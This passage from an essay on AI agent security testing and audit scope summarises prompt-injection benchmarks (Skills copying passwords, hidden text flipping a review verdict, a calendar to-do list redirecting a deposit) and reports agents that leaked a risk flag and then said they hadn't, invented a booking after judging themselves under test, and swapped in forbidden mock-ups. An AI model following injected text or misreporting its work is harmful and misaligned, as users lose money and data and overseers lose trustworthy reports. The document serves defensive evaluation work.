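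Several of these ideas would suit the expense agent. For example, a tester could put a fake bank account number in a colleague's claim and check whether it appears in the agent's output. But isolation, canaries and introspection mostly make results more trustworthy for the parts already in the test, and they don't add a missing login. Of the article's remedies, live evaluation helps most with that kind of omission, because a real portal includes its real login.

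### Fresh attacks and live systems

Live evaluation means testing agents against systems that people use. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. A new agent called ARTEMIS came second overall with nine valid findings. The agents struggled with graphical interfaces, a weakness that a benchmark confined to the command line would not have revealed.

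For prompt injection, a recurring public competition serves some of the same purposes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers plan to use new scenarios and current models each time because, they note, recent attacks easily bypass defences for which attack success rates of 0% were once reported.

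The attacks in this contest were new, but the environments were simplified. In some scenarios, a language model or prepared responses supplied the tool outputs, and the agents that used a screen worked on lightweight web pages. Each attacker controlled one piece of text, and the agent had a single turn to respond. However, participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen in practice. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, a newer Gray Swan contest offers prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the scaffolds that companies use in real products.

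### Starting from what the agent must protect

Testers who write new attacks must still choose which surfaces to attack. Benchmark builders often start with documented attacks, so they can easily miss a surface that has received little attention. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeClawArena, a benchmark that starts instead from the security properties an agent should keep. The benchmark tests OpenClaw and two related assistants, which run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, passwords and online services. Users can extend these assistants with Skills (sets of instructions from a public marketplace) and Plugins (code that runs inside the assistant's own software).

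Niu and colleagues matched each part of the assistant to a part of an ordinary computer and asked which protection the computer had and the assistant lacked. For example, an operating system stops one program from reading another's memory. The assistant puts the user's request, the files it reads and the text of its Skills into one shared context, where any of them can override the others. This comparison led to five principles:

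- keep programs isolated from each other
- give each one only the access it needs
- protect stored memory, settings and logs
- check what crosses a trust boundary
- keep data separate from instructions

They then grouped the principles by where a violation would occur, which gave four attack surfaces and 406 tasks. The rates below are averages over five models. SeClaw is a version of OpenClaw with added defences and fewer features.

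| Surface | Example of an attack | Tasks | Success on OpenClaw | Success on SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and Plugins | A Skill tells the agent to copy passwords into its memory file | 100 | 68.0% | 24.8% |
| Stored memory and settings | A document plants an instruction that the agent follows in a later session | 60 | 55.7% | 45.3% |
| Data leaving the agent | The agent reads a password in its own log and repeats it | 146 | 42.6% | 30.5% |
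| Prompt injection through documents | Hidden text makes the agent report "accept" when the document says "reject" | 100 | 53.6% | 45.0% |

The researchers ran the real assistant in a fresh container for each task and simulated only the Google services it connects to. They planted fake passwords with unique random endings, then used a program to search for them in nine places, including replies, outgoing messages and logs.

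Niu and colleagues compared SafeClawArena with seven earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and found that none had dedicated tasks for the first three surfaces. This comparison favours their own benchmark because they chose the surfaces. Their stronger point is that the earlier benchmarks that ran agents used scaffolds written for the test, which typically lack features such as a permanent log or a Plugin loader and so can't test attacks through them.

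The results depended heavily on both the model and the software around it. Across 15 combinations, the overall attack success rate ranged from 20.2% to 69.7%. Malicious Plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and on NemoClaw, the third assistant, whichever model was running, because their code never passes through the model. They always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load Plugins that come with Skills. This zero success rate is a genuine result, unlike the failure of attacks on administrator functions in the expense portal copy, because the feature is missing from the product as well as the test. In exchange for this protection, SeClaw's users lose the feature.

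The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the best argument for broader testing. Moving it from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the success rate of attacks through Skills and Plugins from 67% to 34%, but the rate for prompt injection rose from 58% to 71%, and the overall rate barely changed. A tester who covered only one of these surfaces would have concluded that SeClaw made the model either much safer or more dangerous. For GPT-5.4, by contrast, the same move cut the overall rate from 69.7% to 21.9%.

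Another way to widen a test is to cover more services. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, including versions of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Their 6,682 tasks include 3,876 attacks, which an automated attacker can place in prompts, tool descriptions, Skills or the data in the environment, or in a combination of these. In one example, a calendar note asks the agent to work through a to-do list. Each instruction looks harmless by itself, but one item changes the user's emergency contact to the attacker and another sends a deposit to that contact.

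The success rate of attacks by someone other than the user ranged from 17.7% against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% against Google's agent software with Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks through tools and Skills generally succeeded more often than attacks through environment data, which many benchmarks rely on. Chen and colleagues optimized the attacks against one agent and reused them on the others, so attacks tailored to each agent would probably succeed more often.

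Chen and colleagues report that this breadth required about 16,000 hours of expert work over 20 months, plus $120,000 in AI model usage fees. Even so, each environment reproduces only the "core functionalities" of the original service.

### What realism adds, and where simulation still misleads

The tests described so far in this section all involve an attack, but an agent can also leak data without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of this by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The testers gave three models 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking a flight. The tools came from widely used software, sometimes with adaptations. The testers deliberately left irrelevant material in the environment, such as unrelated files and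 history in a code repository. The agent therefore had to decide what to read and what to pass on, which a folder of clean sample receipts would not require.

This realism revealed failures that checking only task completion would have missed. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every requirement for completing the task, but none of their runs was fully safe. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about an internal risk flag. It then told the customer about the flag and reported that it hadn't.

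The two institutes also built their test software separately, which makes the exercise useful for judging simulation itself. On the tasks designed in Singapore, one model was both fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs with Singapore's software and 35.0% with Korea's. Its safety results were almost the same, so the difference came from how often it completed the task correctly. Singapore relied more on mock tools and Korea used some live ones, but they also simulated the user differently and set different limits on run length, so Baek and colleagues can't say which choice mattered. Readers couldn't have told from either institute's score alone that it depended so much on the test software.

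Some runs went wrong because of the simulation. In the flight-booking task, one agent couldn't open the booking site, decided that it was in a "demo/test environment" and made up a reservation. Remarks about being in a test were rare and occurred only in this task. In another run, the language model playing the customer invented a confirmation number and flight times when the agent asked for them, and the agent carried on as if the booking were real. Giving the simulated customer more background reduced this problem.

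Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "NA" and left it out of the score when the agent never reached the risk it covered. For example, if an agent doesn't send an email, nobody can judge whether the email would have leaked anything. For one model on the Korean tasks, 2.5% of safety criteria were "NA" in Singapore's software and 19.1% in Korea's. The language model that graded the runs still made at least one doubtful decision. An agent had read only the titles of some software issues, not the text that contained the sensitive data. The grader called this safe, but a human reviewer thought it should be "NA" because the agent had never had to handle the data.

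### What a wider test still leaves out

Supporters of omission statements can reply that testing more never removes the need to say what is missing. Niu and colleagues accept that "no fixed task set can anticipate every adversary". Their prompt injection tasks, for instance, cover documents that the user asks the agent to read but not those it opens by itself on a schedule. Searching a product's source code for weaknesses helps, but it can miss even known flaws. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for attack paths in the code and then tries them on a running copy. The system exploited 59.3% of 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 agent projects, compared with 38.4% for the general coding agent Codex.

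Live tests can also hurt people who never agreed to take part, which is one reason builders use copies. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge this danger and the difficulty of comparing results from a changing system. They suggest combining a stable set of tasks with a smaller live set, which seems sensible. If the vendor agrees, the expense agent's live tests could use a separate account on the real portal with payments switched off. The developer would then have to disclose that nobody had tested payments.

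Automating test creation can introduce gaps that no person chose. The agents in *CVE-Factory* took an average of 48 minutes to turn a vulnerability report into a test, which takes experts 5 to 24 hours. But of 499 tests that the system reported as successful, 187 failed a manual check. The most common fault, in 94 cases, was a mock-up in place of the real software, which the agents' instructions prohibited. Some of that software was no longer available, but in other cases an agent had decided that the original was too complex to build.

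Testing more and reporting what was not tested are mostly compatible. A wider test changes which rows of an omission statement are marked "exercised", and the remaining rows show testers where to work next. The date and version fields matter more when tests are refreshed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) accordingly recommends explicit version numbers for tasks, environments and graders.

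Reporting known gaps does take time away from testing, but writing them down might take only a few days, which is very little of the time a project like DTap requires. A more serious worry is that a developer might publish a list of gaps and then feel no need to close them. Where a failure would be severe, as with password reset, disclosing the gap is not enough, and the developer should either test that surface or prevent the agent from using it.

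## The case for outside auditors who check the scope

Omission statements and wider tests share a weakness because both let the developer decide what belongs to the product. The developer of the expense agent could argue that the login belongs to the company that runs the portal. The omission statement would then leave out the login, even if every row in it was accurate. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want independent auditors to examine developers' work. The strongest proposals also give the auditor a say over the scope, meaning what the examination covers. Security testers and accountants have dealt with this problem for decades, and some of their rules are much better than others at preventing omissions.

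### How other fields handle exclusions

A penetration test is an authorized attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. The client and the testers agree on the targets beforehand, partly because attacking a system without permission can be a crime. A 2008 guide from the US standards agency NIST, SP 800-115, includes a template for this agreement, called the "rules of engagement", that covers the scope, the assumptions and limitations, and the addresses that testers may and may not attack. The client largely sets the boundary and doesn't have to justify it. A careful report states the exclusions, but a customer who only hears that a product "passed a penetration test" won't know about them.

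The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is stricter. It covers every system that stores, processes or transmits card data, plus any system that connects to these or could affect their security. A shop can leave its warehouse computers out only if it has isolated them from the card data, and penetration testers must try to break that isolation at least once a year. The shop therefore has to show that an exclusion is safe, and if the isolation fails, the warehouse computers are back in scope. The industry's guidance on penetration testing also recommends a statement of limitations, such as restricted testing hours.

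Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards and operating systems. The developer writes a document that defines the "target of evaluation", the part of the product that the evaluators will examine, usually one version with particular settings. The document also lists assumptions about where the product will be used, for example that administrators are trustworthy. Evaluators check this document before testing the product. Governments and industry groups also publish "protection profiles", which set minimum requirements for a type of product, so a buyer can insist on a profile instead of accepting the developer's own choice of what to evaluate. The certificate applies only to the evaluated configuration, and the evaluators don't check whether the assumptions hold at a customer's site.

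ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security in an organization, comes closest to the omission statement. The organization goes through a list of 93 controls and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the ones it uses and gives a reason for each one it leaves out. But the organization chooses which departments and services the certificate covers. It has to document that boundary but doesn't have to justify each department outside it, so a company could give good reasons for every missing control and still certify only one office.

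In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls. Management describes the system and may "carve out" a subcontractor, such as a cloud provider. Management then explains what the subcontractor does and which controls it assumes the subcontractor has, and the auditor states in the opinion that the examination did not cover those controls. The developer of the expense agent could similarly carve out the portal's login. Readers would learn about the exclusion, but management would not have to give a reason for it.

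Financial auditors have the strongest response to missing evidence. Under an international standard, ISA 705, auditors who can't get enough evidence must change their opinion. If the gap could matter to only one part of the accounts, such as stock in a warehouse that nobody could visit, they give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of that gap. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they issue a disclaimer and give no opinion. If the client's management has restricted the audit, the auditors ask management to lift the restriction, tell the board if it refuses, and look for other evidence. In serious cases they may have to resign.

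| Practice | Who sets the boundary | Who must justify an exclusion | What the exclusion does to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Client, in agreement with the testers | Usually nobody | Limits what the report covers |
| PCI DSS | The standard | The business, by isolating the system, which testers then check | None if the isolation holds; otherwise the system is in scope |
| Common Criteria | Developer, or a published profile | Developer, if a profile requires the feature | Restricts the certificate to one configuration |
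| ISO 27001 | Organization | Organization, for each missing control but not for each department left out | Restricts the certificate to the stated scope |
| SOC 2 carve-out | Management | Nobody | The opinion excludes the subcontractor's controls |
| ISA 705 | Accounting rules, with the auditor judging the evidence | The auditor explains the gap | Qualified opinion or disclaimer |

### The expense portal under two of these rules

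Suppose the developer of the expense agent treats reimbursements the way PCI DSS treats card data. Every component that could redirect a payment is then in scope by default, including the login, password-reset emails, administrator functions, file uploads and the agent's mailbox. The developer might want to exclude the administrator functions because the agent works under an ordinary employee's account. The tester would first sign in as that employee and try to change a colleague's bank details by sending a request to the server. The exclusion is reasonable if the server rejects this and all similar requests; otherwise, the administrator functions belong in the test. The developer's copy of the portal lacks these functions, so the tester would need the real portal or a faithful copy of it. Sending a few dozen requests is still much less work than building an administrator system for the test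 environment.

Under a rule like ISA 705, the auditor's opinion depends on how broad the developer's claim is. Suppose the vendor of the portal refuses to let anyone attack its login page. The auditor would look for other evidence, such as the vendor's own penetration test. If there is none, the auditor could still support the claim that the agent resists 98% of injection attempts through receipts, because that claim isn't about the login. If the developer instead claims that the agent is safe to use with the company's portal, the auditor would have to qualify the opinion: "except for attacks through login and password reset, which we could not examine". If nobody had tested the administrator functions or file uploads either, the auditor should probably issue a disclaimer.

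An auditor could combine the card-industry rule, which is better for finding the gap, with the accounting rule, which is better for showing it in the conclusion. The auditor would start with everything that can affect the money, require a test before excluding anything, and change the opinion when a test is impossible.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

The best-known advocate of independent AI audits is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the think tank works on how to make outside audits effective and universal. Fortune (2026) described its central idea as not letting AI companies "grade their own homework". The Decoder put its funding at $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

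Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out the proposal in detail. They want outside experts with access to confidential information to check the safety and security claims of companies whose models are at most about a year behind the state of the art. Several of their recommendations concern scope:

- the audit report describes any exclusions and the reason for each, such as limited resources, irrelevance or denied access
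- auditors can change the scope during the audit, because important problems may only come to light then
- auditors check that the system they tested matches the one in use, including its settings

Under these rules, the report on the expense agent would probably cover the missing login. The auditor would compare the copied portal with the real one, notice that the copy's login accepted any password, and either test the real login or record why they didn't.

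Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a company may submit its best-behaved product for audit while its internal tools have broader permissions. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, such as a portal with hidden administrator buttons and an agent with a command line.

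If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to "make adverse inferences", citing ISA 705 as a precedent. This seems to go further than the accounting standard. Accountants need evidence of a misstatement before they call accounts wrong, and when they are refused access, they normally qualify the opinion or give none. The difference matters for the expense agent, whose developer may want to give the auditor access to the login but lack the vendor's permission. The auditor could then fairly say it cannot tell whether the login is safe, but it should not assume the login is unsafe.

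The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. A level 1 audit lasts a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A level 2 audit takes months, draws on internal documents and staff interviews, and might cost $1 million or more. Level 3 would involve years of continuous access. Level 4 would be designed to catch deliberate deception and is not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 in the near term for the most advanced companies.

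A level 1 audit may not be enough to check the scope. At that level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and can't detect systems that it doesn't disclose. They could confirm every row in an omission statement without noticing that one was missing. This is a smaller problem for a product that customers can use, such as the expense portal, because the auditor can sign in and see that it has a login and an upload form. Administrator functions and internal connections are harder to find from outside.

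The AI Evaluator Forum, a newer body, is working on common terms for such assessments. It listed speakers at its launch from AVERI, the policy research organization RAND, and the evaluation groups METR and Transluce, among others. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and restrictions on publishing, according to Brundage and colleagues. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on the results. A reader could learn that a developer had restricted the evaluator's access, but not necessarily whether the agreed scope was sensible.

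Current practice is much looser. Brundage and colleagues describe assessments done under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, where the public sometimes doesn't learn the evaluator's name. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the reports averaged 0.15 for information about how auditors were chosen and paid. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), supports outside assessments "where appropriate" as a complement to internal ones, but in a voluntary system the developer decides when they are appropriate.

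In autumn 2026, METR published separate reviews of two named sections of an Anthropic risk report, one on automated research and one on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Their titles make clear that neither review covers the whole report. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for third-party evaluators.

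Audits of this kind might still not cover our expense portal. Brundage and colleagues deliberately focus on companies that develop frontier models and exclude those that only integrate other companies' systems. They do count a company as a developer if it extends a model significantly, for example by adding tool use, so the firm behind the expense agent is a borderline case. They accept that audits of model developers need to be combined with assessments of particular deployments, and someone would have to check the login as part of a deployment assessment.

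### What the law requires

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring developers to state what they did not test. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, but companies that sign it must have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

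Signatories also write a report on each model for the EU's AI Office. It must explain how they assume people will use the model and build it into other systems, and the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. A developer could mention an untested login in this report. But the report is about large-scale risks from a model, so it doesn't have to cover each part of a product.

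Three US states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same disclosures, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. None of the three requires developers to state what their assessments left out.

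All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a summary that hid an important gap, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. They also define catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that redirects a company's expense payments would almost never reach that threshold. Developers who redact part of a published document must describe what they removed and why, but that requirement doesn't cover tests that nobody ran.

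Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Large developers must commission one every year from 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and bans payment that depends on the result. The audit report must describe the method, the information the auditor reviewed and any material departures from the law. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

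The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law, much of which requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it. If the framework omits a surface, the developer could leave that surface untested and still pass. An auditor might close this gap by reading the law's requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards" to include the accountants' rule on missing evidence. But Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no universally accepted and detailed audit criteria yet, so the wording may mean little until somebody writes them.

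| Rules | Independent check | Must developers state what the tests left out? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | External evaluators, with two exemptions | Partly, through assumptions and the conditions under which the safety argument fails |
| California SB 53 | None required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | No, but the audit report describes its method and the information reviewed |

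California and New York both considered requiring audits. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, one version of SB 53 required them from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. New York's bill also required them until legislators removed the provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York law still lets the state's financial regulator consider extra reporting requirements, so the regulator might be able to ask developers to report what their evaluations omit without a new law, at least for catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement.

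### Where the comparison is weak

Certification in other fields has often failed to prevent harm, sometimes because the product behaved differently outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut pollution, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" as a danger for AI evaluations.

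Supporters of outside auditors can cite the same case, because independent researchers exposed the problem by testing the cars on real roads. They could do so because nobody had limited them to the official laboratory test. An AI auditor who must accept the developer's copy of the portal is in a weaker position than those researchers were.

A second case, closer to the expense portal, illustrates how even a strict scope rule depends on somebody finding all the connections. The retailer Target was certified under PCI DSS in September 2013. Within a few months, attackers had used login details taken from a refrigeration contractor to enter the company's network and steal about 40 million card numbers. The contractor had access for billing and project management, which have nothing to do with card payments. Under PCI DSS, any system with a path to the card data should have been in scope, so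 either the assessors had drawn the boundary wrongly or the barriers inside the network didn't hold.

Clients also have reasons to negotiate a narrow scope. They usually choose and pay the auditor, who may want another contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Cooley advises that audit findings can become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, so developers have another reason to exclude components that could produce damaging findings. The Illinois ban on payment tied to results helps, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year.

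Standard contracts and published terms would make such choices easier to see. Brundage and colleagues also want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. In other industries, auditors may have to limit any one client to 10% or 15% of their fees, but this could be hard in AI because there are few frontier developers. A fixed scope rule like the one for card data would probably help more. A developer can't negotiate the login out of scope if the rule includes everything that can redirect a payment. Nobody has written such a rule for AI agents, and it would have to be specific to each kind of product.

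The hardest objection is that agents change faster than auditors can assess them. A developer can alter the agent's instructions, add a tool or switch to a new model in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and accept that an audit's accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. An annual audit can't keep up, and repeating a full one is too expensive. If the expense agent changed materially every month, twelve level 1 audits would cost roughly $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year.

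They propose checking each part as often as it changes. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year, and review new releases when they happen. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts and flag the certificate when its conditions no longer hold. For the expense agent, the certificate could list the model, tools, permissions and portal version, and lapse when any of them changed materially. However, there is no consensus yet on what counts as a material change in an AI system. The certificate will lapse every week if the threshold is too low, and may still look valid after the portal adds single sign-on if it is too high.

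A smaller service might be more practical for ordinary products. An auditor could spend a few days comparing the developer's omission statement with the real product, without repeating any of the developer's tests. The auditor would sign in with several kinds of account, list the components that can affect money or private data, and ask about any missing from the statement. This would not show whether the tests were good, but it would address the problem that the developer alone decides what to list. The check is also cheap enough to repeat after a major release.

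The auditor would need to watch how the developer describes this service. Accountants have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. A purchasing manager who reads "independently audited" may likewise assume that somebody attacked the login, unless the scope appears next to that phrase.

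Publishing the scope may cause problems. Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have a standardized summary of each audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance, but they write in a footnote that details of the scope would often be inappropriate to disclose publicly.

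## The case for withholding some omissions

The footnote by Brundage and colleagues reflects the real difficulty that attackers and competitors can also read an omission statement written for buyers. Some developers want to keep such information private because it might direct attackers to weak points, reveal trade secrets or spoil a test for later models. People who write evaluation reports also complain that long forms take time and lead to empty answers.

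### What an attacker would learn

According to the sample record for the expense agent, the 2% rate excludes attacks through password-reset emails. A buyer would read this as a warning, but it might also give an attacker the idea of trying such emails. Developers usually fix the flaws their tests find, so an untested surface is more likely to still have a flaw that is easy to exploit. Anthropic gives a similar reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explaining that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive".

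How much the list helps an attacker depends on how much time the attacker has. Suppose the expense product has ten surfaces. The developer tested seven and fixed what it found, so each of those has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could find in a day. Each of the three untested surfaces has a 30% chance. An attacker with three days who picks surfaces at random finds a flaw about a third of the time. With the list, the same attacker tries the three untested surfaces and succeeds about two-thirds of the time. But an attacker with ten days can try all ten surfaces and succeeds about 76% of the time, with or without the list.

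These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the list mostly helps attackers who spend little time on each target. It only saves time for patient attackers. Automated tools such as ARTEMIS, which came second in the university network test, also make a complete search cheaper for everyone.

Attackers also look for weaknesses without a published list to guide them. METR (2026) disclosed that in May somebody systematically probed its public systems, found an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident, and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through it. METR presumably didn't know the endpoint was open, so it could not have included the endpoint in such a list.

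Keeping an omission secret achieves least when outsiders can already examine the part of the system that wasn't tested. Anyone can find the expense portal's login page, for example, and request a password reset. A developer has a better case for withholding omissions that involve administrator functions ordinary employees never see, or a gap in the software that monitors the agent, because these are harder to find.

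Security engineers have distrusted this kind of secrecy since at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Only the key should have to remain secret, because it is easy to change. NIST's guidance on servers likewise advises against relying on the secrecy of a system's implementation. The portal's login isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing that it went untested. But Kerckhoffs was advising designers on what to rely on, which doesn't mean that announcing a weakness is harmless. A developer who is about to test the login may reasonably want a few weeks to do so before disclosing the omission.

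Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual compromise for known flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the details come out afterwards. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. In 2025 it began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it names the affected product but withholds the technical details until later.

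"We did not test password reset" reveals less than an announcement that a product has a flaw awaiting a patch, because there may be no flaw, but it also reveals more because it names a specific component. No patch is on the way for an untested component, so there is no obvious point at which to end the secrecy. If the testers noticed something suspicious before they stopped, such as a reset link that worked twice, they have found a possible flaw. They should report it privately and leave it out of the public statement until someone has fixed it.

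This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. A fairly simple direct test would give two groups of professional testers the same product, show only one group the list of untested surfaces, and compare how long each group takes to find a working attack. The result would probably differ between a login page and a hidden server function, so one experiment wouldn't answer the question for every product.

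### Trade secrets and spoiled tests

The commercial argument already has some support in law. California's SB 53 lets large AI developers redact the documents it makes them publish, where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law therefore lets them withhold content but generally expects them to show where they have done so. Staufer and colleagues, who want auditors to report much more than they do now, accept redaction as a "simple, well-precedented approach" to sensitive information, citing companies that redact documents when they go public.

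For the expense agent, the details of an omission are more likely to reveal a trade secret than the omission itself. A competitor learns almost nothing from "administrator functions: absent", but it might learn a good deal from a list of the vendor's server addresses or from an explanation that the developer skipped approvals because a new approval system is due in June.

Publishing details of the environment can also spoil the test, since later models may memorize the malicious invoices, as they may the answers to old benchmarks. The omission statement carries a similar risk, because an agent that has read that the test portal accepts any password could recognize the test and might behave better there than in real use. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing "login: stubbed" and keeping the stub's exact behaviour private until it retires the environment.

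### The cost of long forms

The effort that reporting takes is another argument for a shorter public document, separate from secrecy. Reuel and colleagues write that forms and checklists "impose a high cognitive burden", duplicate work across teams and produce records that readers can't easily compare. Staufer and colleagues concede that their own audit cards would take time that auditors often lack, and that the burden would be greatest for small organizations and urgent evaluations.

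In the interviews, one practitioner who develops evaluations and writes reports on them said that many reports leave out how evaluators were chosen and trained because the writers lack time or think the technical details are enough. The same person said that resources, including time, are hard to measure in a chaotic situation. Two others said that policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. A table with thirty rows might therefore take days to complete and still not be read by the people it was meant to help.

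Letting developers withhold entries could also add to the empty answers that forms tend to get. If "withheld for security" requires no explanation, a busy or embarrassed developer could write it in every difficult row.

The form could be shorter without dropping the important rows. In their interviews, Reuel and colleagues asked which items were "blocking", meaning that people couldn't do their work without them, and which were merely "enriching". For the expense agent, the blocking rows would be those for surfaces that can redirect a payment or expose private files. The developer could describe these properly and cover the rest in a sentence. But somebody has to decide which rows are blocking, and a developer might be tempted to classify an embarrassing gap as enriching.

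### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outside evaluator can still report when the developer controls the evidence. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

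METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The case is weak evidence for the security objection, because this reason concerns trade secrets, and perhaps the pace of AI development, rather than attackers.

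METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, which is a fair point in favour of withholding, but it still described all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

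METR also reported a real omission. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Readers know that nobody completed the check, but they don't know the figures. An omission statement for the expense agent could work the same way.

The redactions left readers with evidence that supports only a much vaguer conclusion. In its main published analysis, METR uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration. METR had other evidence for preferring a figure near two, but readers can't check how good it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in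 2027*, raises a similar problem with the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted. He reads the assessment as finding none that would stop further acceleration. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published otherwise.

Other redactions mattered less. METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato listed these in reply to a reader's question and added that none had affected METR's conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that it had marked every redaction important to its conclusions. With a statement like this, readers can learn whether the missing material should worry them without seeing anything confidential.

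### Layered disclosure

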